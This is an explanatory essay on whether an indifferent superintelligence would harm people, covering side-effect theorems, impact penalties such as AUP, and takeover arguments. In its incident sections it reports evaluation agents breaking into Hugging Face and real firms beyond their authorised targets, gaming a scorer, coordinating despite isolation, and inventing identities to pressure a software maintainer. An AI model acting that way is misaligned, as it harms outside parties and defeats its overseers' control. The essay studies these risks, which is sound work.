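He describes a remedy himself in the same conversation. He usually listens to podcasts at one and a half times normal speed, or twice when he is concentrating, and finds ordinary speech painfully slow by comparison. Listening this way requires only a recording, not surgery on the speaker. A machine could also record anything people said and play it back faster at any time.

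Musk would rather speed people up with Neuralink's implants. Ma (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip* that the company's immediate work is medical, for people with damage to the brain or spinal cord. Musk hopes that an implant might carry a megabit per second within about five years. By his own figures, the machine would communicate at a terabit per second, so a person with that implant would still be a million times slower. If slowness makes people like trees to the machine, they would still be like trees with the implant. Musk also sells the implants, which is a reason to be careful with his argument but not to think it false.

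When the host, Lex Fridman, asks what use humans would be to a superintelligence, Musk suggests that people might supply its will. The cortex, the part of the brain that does most of our planning, is much cleverer than the older limbic system, yet it spends much of its effort getting the limbic system food and sex. Perhaps an AI would serve people in the same way.

The example shows that a clever system can work for a simple one without getting bored, but not that it will. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same body, and neither can reproduce without the other. An AI on a separate computer has no such tie to us unless somebody builds one in. Like Lovelock, Musk is relying on the machine to need people, which he offers as a possibility in what he calls a benign scenario.

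### Ants and animals

Two other well-known comparisons don't involve speed. In a 2015 Reddit Q&A, the physicist Stephen Hawking asked readers to imagine that they were in charge of a hydroelectric project and that there was an anthill in the valley they were about to flood. The ants would drown even if the readers had nothing against them. In the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared our future with the way people treat animals. He said that people are often fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities.

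Hawking's ants are like the colony under the builder's foundations. Sutskever's version is slightly more generous because it allows for affection, but the animals can still be harmed because the road matters more to people. Road builders in several countries build bridges for deer, partly to protect the deer and partly because a driver who hits one can die.

Ants also appear in an argument unrelated to indifference. Conitzer considers what it would take to align humans with ants, and uses this to argue that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct in any sensible way. This difficulty would remain even if the machine wanted to follow our instructions.

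### How many trees people have removed

People who compare humans with trees rarely mention what has happened to trees. In 2015, Thomas Crowther and colleagues produced the first continuous global map of tree numbers, in *Mapping tree density at a global scale*. Earlier estimates relied on satellites, which can show that land is wooded but are much worse at showing how many trees are there. Crowther's team began with more than 400,000 ground-based estimates of tree density, according to The Conversation's *Global count shows tree numbers have halved since dawn of human civilisation*. *Three trillion trees* (2015) explains that they combined forest inventories with satellite images and used supercomputers to map the world at a resolution of one square kilometre.

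The world has an estimated 3.04 trillion trees, more than seven times the earlier figure of about 400 billion. Nearly half, 1.39 trillion, grow in tropical and subtropical forests. Another 0.74 trillion grow in the cold forests of the far north, and 0.61 trillion in temperate regions.

The team also estimated that people cut down more than 15 billion trees a year and that the total has fallen by about 46 per cent since the start of civilisation. Nature's *Global count reaches 3 trillion trees* (2021) dates the decline from the beginnings of farming, about 12,000 years ago. If the 46 per cent fall and the modern count of 3 trillion are both right, there were once about 5.6 trillion trees and people have removed about 2.6 trillion of them. The historical total is much less certain than the modern one, because there are no tree counts from that time. In India Environment Portal's *Scientists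 reveal there are 3tn trees in the world in latest count*, Crowther says he hadn't expected human activity to be the strongest influence on tree density in every type of habitat.

People cut down about one tree in 200 each year. The damage builds up over thousands of years, but someone who watched a forest for only one year might reasonably conclude that people leave trees alone. A mind 10,000 times faster than ours would do 12,000 years' worth of thinking in a little over 14 months, though clearing the land would take it far longer.

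The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated in its *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* that forests cover 4.14 billion hectares, about a third of all land. Between 2015 and 2025, people cleared around 10.9 million hectares a year, roughly the area of Bulgaria. New and returning forest reduced the net loss to about 4.1 million hectares a year. Clearing has slowed since the 1990s, when people cleared 17.6 million hectares a year.

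An earlier FAO survey based on satellite images attributed almost 90 per cent of deforestation between 2000 and 2018 to farming. Just over half of the cleared land became cropland and most of the rest became pasture. A farmer who clears a wood means to remove the trees, so their loss isn't strictly a side effect, unlike the loss of the beetles and birds that lived in them. But he has nothing against trees, and he usually wants the land for soya or cattle rather than the timber.

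Logging is different because loggers want the tree itself. Botanic Gardens Conservation International, a network of botanic gardens, found in 2021 that crops threatened 29 per cent of tree species and logging threatened 27 per cent. Trees therefore provide real examples of both Critch's picture, in which the stronger party has a use for the body, and the more common picture, in which it only wants the ground.

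In October 2024 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, reported that at least 16,425 of the 47,282 tree species it had assessed, more than one in three, were at risk of extinction. Trees as a group will be here for a very long time, but a species with a small range, such as a magnolia that grows on only one mountainside, could still die out.

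### Which trees are still standing

Three trillion trees have survived, for several reasons. Many grow where people have no use for the land. The northern forests contain about a quarter of the world's trees, largely because it is too cold there to grow wheat. Trees remain on steep slopes and in swamps for similar reasons. Svedic has this kind of safety in mind. It ends when the stronger party finds a use for the land, as people have done in parts of the north by flooding valleys for hydroelectric power.

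Other trees survive because people need what they produce. Farmers plant rubber trees by the million and protect them from disease and fire, but usually cut them down after 25 or 30 years, when the flow of latex declines and a young tree would produce more. The rubber tree's position matches that of humans in Lovelock's account, in which cyborgs tolerate us, "initially at least", because of the useful things we do.

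Some trees survive because people like them. About a fifth of the world's forest is in legally protected areas. Carbon Brief's *New map reveals astronomical scale of human impact on forests* reports that a tree-planting campaign raised its target to a trillion trees in response to Crowther's count. But people can love trees and still save only a sample of them. Kew Gardens, Lovelock's favourite example, has more than 10,000 trees, all cared for by people who know a great deal about them. People elsewhere cut down 15 billion trees a year, or about as many as Kew has every half a minute.

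It is hard to find a tree that people kept or cut down because it was slow. Yews grow very slowly, and some in British churchyards are well over a thousand years old because people left them there. Eucalyptus grows so fast that Brazilian companies plant it for paper pulp and fell it after about seven years. Rocks are slower than any tree, and people quarry them when they need stone. In each case, what people did depended on what they wanted from the tree or rock, or from the ground under it.

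The way people treat trees gives some support to the disinterest step, because most people give most trees no thought. It gives very little support to the safety step, because the same people live on food from land where trees used to be. Nobody would say that machines had ignored us if the present human population fell by 46 per cent, or almost four billion people.

### Where the comparison fails

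People have cleared nearly half of the world's trees, even though they depend on trees for timber, fruit, shade and much of their rainfall, and many have long understood this. A machine that needed nothing from humans would lack even that reason for restraint. On this point the comparison with trees is too optimistic, at least once a machine can run its own power stations and chip factories. Until then, it would depend on people far more closely than a farmer depends on any particular wood.

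Trees can't bargain with people to be left alone. People could make offers to a superintelligence, although Lovelock found negotiations between humans and cyborgs almost impossible to imagine. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with real power over each other often settle into cooperation or avoidance. If that is right, trees are a misleading example, because they have no power over us that they can choose to use. The argument applies to a machine that people can still hurt or help, but less to one as far ahead of them as the speed step assumes.

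Trees also can't fight back or build anything that would. People might build a rival superintelligence, and *But why would the AI kill us* suggests that a machine may find it easier to get rid of us than to protect everything it owns from whatever we build next. Our ability to resist gives us some protection while the machine is weak, but it also gives the machine a reason to act against us that farmers don't have for clearing trees.

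Trees also had no part in making people, so they couldn't influence whether people would care about them. The companies that train AI systems do have some influence over what those systems care about, though they can't yet be sure of the result. In 2015, the blog World of Weird Things complained that both Svedic and Yudkowsky wrote as if it made no difference how a superintelligence was built, which the blog considered the most important thing about any such machine.

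## Side effects of goals that leave people out, 2014 to 2026

No machine's goal mentions everything, and in November 2014 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, described what tends to happen to the things left out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a reply to Jaron Lanier's Edge.org conversation *The Myth Of AI*, Russell (2014) considers a system that can change many variables but whose objective depends on only some of them. He writes that it will often set the others to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, the result may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

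Suppose a courier company tells its planning software to deliver as many parcels per day as possible. The software controls the routes, the length of the drivers' breaks and the colour of their jackets. The goal mentions neither breaks nor jackets. The software cuts the breaks to zero because they take up time that the drivers could spend on deliveries, but it leaves the jackets alone because their colour doesn't affect how many parcels are delivered. Russell wrote that a system will "often" set the variables its goal leaves out to extreme values, which allows for exceptions such as jacket colour.

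*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that the remark holds for a system that maximises or minimises something, but doubts that it holds for one that only has to bring its variables to plausible values. A factory that must make roughly as many widgets as last year can do what it did last year. The danger returns if the system tries to make the number as certain as possible, as Bostrom's machine does when it keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

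*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that a system would choose extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This is a good reason for a machine to avoid extremes that might backfire on its own goal. The courier software might keep ten-minute breaks if tired drivers crashed the vans. But it would keep them only to get the parcels delivered, and would drop them once the vans could drive themselves.

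### Four goods and one budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about this kind of omission. In their model, a person can change the world only through a robot. The world has a number of attributes, and the person wants more of all of them but can tell the robot about only some. The robot's only aim is to raise those as far as it can. Every attribute counts towards a single physical limit, and once the robot reaches that limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

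Suppose a machine divides a budget of 100 among housing, food, parks and clean rivers. The true value to people is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so the first units of each good are worth more than later ones. An even split gives 4 × √25, or 20, the highest possible value. The machine's goal includes only housing and food, and the machine starts from a split that favours parks and rivers.

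| Housing, food, parks, rivers | Score on the machine's goal | True value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 40, 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 49, 49, 1, 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine makes people better off. By the third row it has made about four-fifths of its total progress, and people are still no worse off than when it started. Anyone who judged it on its results so far would probably let it continue. The last two units it takes from parks and rivers add only 0.14 to its score and lower the true value by about 1.9, and it takes them because its score leaves out that loss.

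Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example, in which the designers of a recommendation system want advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, but put only the first two into its goal. Users benefit for a while, then the benefit levels off and quickly falls. Whichever two attributes the designers choose, the system eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

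The basic result has a short proof. Suppose the robot has settled on a final state in which some omitted attribute is above its minimum. It could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed capacity to raise something in its goal. That would improve its score, so it can't have settled. If the robot does settle, then every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

They prove in their main theorem that if one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough, a robot that pursues any incomplete goal of this kind will eventually take the person below any given level of value, however low. This holds however the robot searches and however carefully the person chose the list. In the budget example, value stops falling at 14.1 because no good can fall below zero and plenty of housing partly makes up for having no parks. If the omitted good were drinking water, value would fall far below 14.1.

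The theorem applies even to a machine whose goal is almost entirely about people. If the goal includes three of the four goods, the machine ends with 33.3 of each of those three and none of the fourth. The true value is then 17.3, still less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem thus covers a helpful machine with a gap in its instructions, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about resources covers machines with little or no concern for the region where people live.

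### When the harm disappears

The result holds only if people want some of everything. If the true value were the sum of the four amounts, every row of the table would be worth 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the condition more generally, saying that pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Where it fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete goal for ever while the person's situation kept returning to an acceptable level. People's preferences seem to meet the condition, since nobody would accept unlimited housing in exchange for all the water.

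The result also depends on the shared budget. If each good has its own budget of 25 and nothing can move between them, the machine can't take anything from parks and rivers, and people keep their 20. If it then finds another 25 each for housing and food somewhere else, the true value rises to 24.1. Its goal still leaves out parks and rivers, but they are now like the colour of the jackets, because the machine can't gain by taking from them.

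Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the shared limit, so their theorem doesn't establish whether people and a superintelligence would have one. The claim that a superintelligence would ignore humans without hurting them depends on whether what people need competes with what the machine wants. Svedic thought it didn't, because he expected the machine to want cold, vacuum and constant sunlight. Those who disagree can point to land, fresh water and electricity, and perhaps to waste heat and lost sunlight, which could affect people even if the machine never used the ground they live on.

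A superintelligence may compete with humans for some of the things they need and not others. A machine that proves theorems has no use for anything a choir uses to sing, but it could use the farmland that feeds the singers. Most of what people value depends on a few physical things like farmland, so a machine could destroy a great deal of it by taking only those things.

### Changing the goal in time

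One remedy in the paper is to make the robot hold everything outside its goal constant, so that it can improve its score only in ways that also help the person. This is safe but not very helpful. Starting from the first row of the table, the robot would have to leave parks and rivers at 40 each, and it could do nothing useful because housing and food already share their 20 units evenly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the remedy is also hard to arrange, because the robot has to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

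The other remedy is to let the person replace the goal at regular intervals or turn the robot off. This fails if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy a vast amount of something people need for a tiny gain in its score. The best guarantee then comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise something in its goal. If the person always includes in the goal the attributes that matter most at the moment, each short stretch of work makes things better.

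Combining the two remedies gives the best result. The person names the attribute that most needs raising and the one that can best be lowered, and the robot holds the rest constant. In the budget example, the robot would first even out housing and parks at 25 each, then do the same for food and rivers. After two rounds, people would have the full 20.

The person can correct the goal in time only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than we do may still be slow enough for a monthly review if it has to wait for concrete to set. But a machine with fast tools of its own could get from the third row of the table to the last between two reviews.

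The remedy also works only if the person can still change the goal. The robot in the model never resists such a change, but Omohundro's chess-playing robot would, because a new goal would mean less chess. The remedy is therefore useful for a machine that accepts correction but has little bearing on one that no longer listens to people.

### Penalties for side effects

Economists know a version of this problem from contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a system's goal to such a contract. People who sign contracts can usually rely on law and custom to fill the gaps. If a contract to move boxes doesn't mention a vase in the way, a mover still won't knock it over. A robot that gets credit only for moving boxes may well knock it over if the vase is on the shortest path.

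From about 2016, several researchers tried to make machines generally avoid disturbing things, so that nobody would have to list every object, such as a vase, that a machine shouldn't break. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It scores each state of the world by how quickly the agent could still reach it. If the score shrinks by a tenth for every step needed, a state three steps away scores 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The agent receives a penalty when its action makes states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Smashing a vase brings a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact.

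The difficult part was deciding what to compare the action with. Krakovna's team tested the options in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person waiting to eat it. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state may take the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone. In another, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. If the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent never acted, where the vase breaks, the agent has an incentive to put the vase back after collecting the reward. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, combined with relative reachability, avoided both mistakes in the tests.

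The sushi example shows a risk in trying to protect people this way. A machine designed to avoid changing the world may also interfere with people to stop them from changing it.

Alexander Turner, who later worked on the power-seeking theorems, developed a related method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It appeared in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) and in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The designer gives the agent its real task and a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue but whose prospects it keeps track of. An action *a* then scores

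*R*(*a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

Here *R*(*a*) is the reward for the real task, *n* is the number of extra goals, and *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at extra goal *i* after acting or after doing nothing. The number λ sets how much disturbances count.

Suppose the straight path past the vase earns 10 and the longer path earns 9. The agent has three extra goals, including displaying flowers in the vase. Smashing the vase lowers how well it could achieve that goal from 8 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the average change is about 2.7. With λ at 1, the straight path scores 7.3, so the agent takes the longer one. With λ at 0.3, the straight path scores 9.2, so the agent takes it and smashes the vase. If λ is very high and every path disturbs something, the agent stays where it is.

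Surprisingly, the extra goals didn't have to be sensible. In simple gridworlds, agents that preserved their ability to pursue randomly chosen goals still completed their tasks and avoided side effects, even though their designers hadn't specified what counted as a side effect. Many goals depend on the same features of the world, so an action that ruins something important will usually also affect the agent's ability to pursue a few of the random goals.

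In 2019, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released SafeLife, a set of larger test worlds that made the task harder. It is based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die or stay put according to their neighbours, so one careless step can set off changes far away. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli reported that agents that preserved their ability to pursue just one random goal finished their tasks in SafeLife with fewer side effects and only a modest loss of performance.

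There is a large gap between these tests and a superintelligence. AUP preserves the agent's own options rather than people's. If a machine floods a valley but could drain it again next year, it has kept most of its options, even though the farmers have lost a harvest. A more capable machine could undo more of its own changes, so this kind of penalty would restrain it less. Someone would also have to build the penalty in and ensure that it survived training. People who expect a superintelligence to pursue its own goals usually assume that its builders failed to give it the goals they wanted.

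By 2026, researchers were using the idea in broader schemes for supervising AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP but lets the designer replace the estimates of *Q*ᵢ with any scoring function. It also adjusts λ while the system is running, so the designer doesn't have to choose between 0.3 and 1. This adjustment gives a mathematical guarantee on how often the system breaks its limits. The designer still has to choose a scoring function that reflects what people care about.

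### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused serious side effects outside a test environment. While OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data.

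OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

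In ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, but this is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not because they had anything against the company. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

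Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is a fair summary of the motive, but the builder who digs up the anthill isn't trying to break things either. The agents knew that someone else owned the servers. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and some expressed ethical doubts, but METR found that these doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. The records fit either a system that gives outsiders no weight or one that gives them too little to affect the outcome.

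METR found no benefit to the agents. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Hugging Face also turned out not to have what they needed to fool the scorer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's efficient robot takes something from people only when doing so improves its score. A real system may take something because it wrongly expects an improvement, so it can harm outsiders even when they have nothing it can use.

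The agents also took a great interest in one another, rather as Schmidhuber predicts. "We've found other agents!" one wrote on discovering the messages. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the rest, and METR saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to cooperate in some of their training, which may explain this. Their cooperation made the attack on an outside company larger, whereas Schmidhuber concludes that machines absorbed in one another will leave people alone.

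Not all of this would carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters against hacking, and OpenAI (2026) maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The agents had also been told to break into something, so their break-ins aren't surprising. They were not superintelligences either. They misunderstood their own test, and METR couldn't say how much their elaborate coordination had helped. Still, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' behaviour itself, as of security.

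### A company the model had never heard of

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, about one in 23,500, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests.

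In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Another model, Mythos 5, put a harmful software package online as part of its attack on a fictional company. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm that checks new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the firm's network. Anthropic notes that the model didn't know the firm existed when it published the package.

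This is inattention rather than indifference, because the model took its surroundings for a simulation and so didn't knowingly put its task ahead of a real firm's interests. The incident is weak evidence of what it would have done if it had known, although it had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it clearly harmed a third party that appeared nowhere in the plan. A machine that never noticed people at all could harm them in the same way.

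In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic suggests, cautiously, that newer models may respond better, but says that three incidents without a controlled comparison can't establish this. If Anthropic is right, training can make a model give some weight to outsiders' interests. That would encourage people who hope to build machines that care about us, but it would not support the argument that machines will be harmless because they find us uninteresting, since the model stopped when it noticed that the company was real.

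Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models were trying to complete the exercise Anthropic had set them, and were running without the monitoring and filters it puts on its public products. Whose goal it was makes little difference to the question of side effects, because the security firm would have been no better off if the model had thought of the exercise itself.

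### People as a means to an end

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own case in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, which had 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

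These agents paid close attention to particular people. In the most serious case, an agent trying to add malicious code to a public software project needed a human to approve the change. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. The maintainer mattered to the agent only for the exercise, but mattered a great deal until the code went in, much as the people who control the door matter to Vinge's prisoner.

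Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name recalls Russell's comparison, but a genie keeps to the wording of the wish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were instructed to earn a passing score using only the intended flaw, and they worked hard to get round that restriction in pursuit of the score.

AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond it, but some agents went beyond it even with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It also warns that a small number of events under such specific conditions can't show how likely this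 behaviour is elsewhere.

The investigation found no real-world harm. A maintainer read the malicious code and refused to approve it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

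## The dispute over the cost of leaving humans alone, 2022 to 2026

The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the galaxy. A superintelligence that could reach all those stars might hardly miss the little that people need. Both sides largely accept this, but they disagree about whether a superintelligence would have any reason to give up even that little.

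### Ants, horses and cows

People who hope to trade with a superintelligence often hear that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, asked why not in *We don't trade with ants*. She thought ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, carrying glue into cracks and checking walls for leaks. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guessed that a colony might work for $5 a day. She worked out from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that a colony can carry about 70 grams a day. She thought the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weighed less than that, so the ants could clean the floor for $5, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

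Grace argued that people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what they want or make them a promise. Even a deal as simple as "leave the house and nobody will poison you" would benefit both sides. A superintelligence could talk to people, so it could offer them deals like that. Grace conceded that the comparison also fails in the other direction, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas machines may eventually do everything better than people. She saw no reason why this had to happen as soon as machines became very powerful.

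Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us* three months later, partly in reply. He gave three reasons a machine with no regard for people would destroy them. It could burn living things for energy, it would have a use for the Sun's light, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another.

Soares recalled, without checking, that burning every living thing on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there, which is roughly right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release around 2 × 10²² joules. The Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in about a day and a half, and the Sun emits it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The fuel would therefore matter only to a machine that was still confined to the Earth and needed energy quickly. But as Soares points out, a machine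 with no regard for life would take both the forests and the Sun's light, as long as the forests yielded more energy than it used to collect them.

Soares also considers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. He answers that nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. Horses lost that kind of protection when cars arrived. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, and most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. Soares agrees that an AI would not kill people if it liked having them around more than anything else it could make from the same matter.

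### What killing people would gain

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, complained in a comment that *But why would the AI kill us* didn't specify how much the machine would gain from killing humans. He guessed that it would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the machine's resources. People spend larger shares than that on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that each year on protecting the environment or honouring gods that most people don't believe in. A very faint preference for keeping people alive, or for seeing them dead, would therefore outweigh the gain in resources.

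He also answered the point about a rival machine. He thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. These answers apply to a machine that has already taken control, but one that is only slightly stronger than humanity may have no way to make itself safe with so few resources.

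Christiano still thought an AI takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people. He expected most of the danger to come from fighting, because AIs at war might seize resources or build recklessly to gain a few days' lead, and killing its opponents might be a weak AI's surest way to win. He thought it possible, but less likely, that an AI would kill people incidentally because it didn't care about them at all.

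Soares replied that he had meant something narrower. He added a sentence at the top of his post to say that the post explains only why a machine that was *truly indifferent* to humanity would destroy it. He acknowledged that his wider case for expecting disaster also depends on whether real machines would be indifferent.

As in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, a completely indifferent machine takes what people need however small the gain, but a machine that cares slightly about people may spare them if the gain is small enough.

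### A gap for sunlight

The Earth's share of sunlight is easy to calculate. By the time the Sun's light has travelled a distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

With *R* at 6,371 kilometres and *d* at 149.6 million kilometres, this gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

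Yudkowsky uses almost the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was answering accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and often argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If a superintelligence built a Dyson shell around the Sun and left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily spare it.

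Someone who expects the machine to spare us can accept all of this. Arnault can easily afford to give away $77, but he still has to want to. If he gave away his whole fortune at random in $77 gifts, he would make only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of ways to spend $77. Yudkowsky adds that if a machine did want to keep people alive, they wouldn't need a large solar system. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

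Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once the machine encloses the Sun, but people might starve instead. A shell between the Sun and the Earth would heat up and radiate that heat away. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, which plants can't use for growth.

Rich people sometimes pay for things that earn them nothing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a post on the website LessWrong, predicts that humanity will survive with a tiny share of the universe's resources. One reader used the Arnault comparison to dispute this but acknowledged that Jeff Bezos had paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the seabed for a museum. The reader added that the public doesn't choose what it gets from billionaires. A machine that spent its $77 on humanity might spend it on storing scans of our brains.

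The comparison also assumes that some machine would want all of the Sun's light. Besides the argument about goals that never run out, Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect such a machine. If an AI escaped from OpenAI into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training a system on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. In one hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model had to steal a secret from a program that had failed to start. It found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the secret.

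The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were persistent on a far larger scale than o1. Persistence at a task is still very different from wanting a star, and o1's task was over once it had the secret. But a single immodest machine would not leave the Sun alone, even if a thousand modest ones did, so anyone who relies on modesty needs every powerful machine to be modest.

### What trade guarantees

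In economics, the law of comparative advantage is a well-known reason to think that the strong gain from trading with the weak. Under this law, two countries can both benefit from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
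|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

Under the law of comparative advantage, both sides can do better by trading than by not trading, but the stronger side may gain more by robbery, and the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. A horse can still pull a cart after the invention of the lorry, but its owner won't keep it if its hay costs more than its work is worth. Yudkowsky also mentions the Europeans who reached the Americas. They could have traded peacefully with the people there, but the land could be worth more to them than its owners' labour.

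For a machine, the difference could be very large. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At 20 megawatts per square kilometre, solar panels on that much land would produce about 40 kilowatts. If the machine could run a mind of human ability on 20 watts, as a brain does, that would power 2,000 of them. If taking the land cost nothing, the machine would do better to leave it to its owner only if that person's work was worth more than the work of 2,000 such minds.

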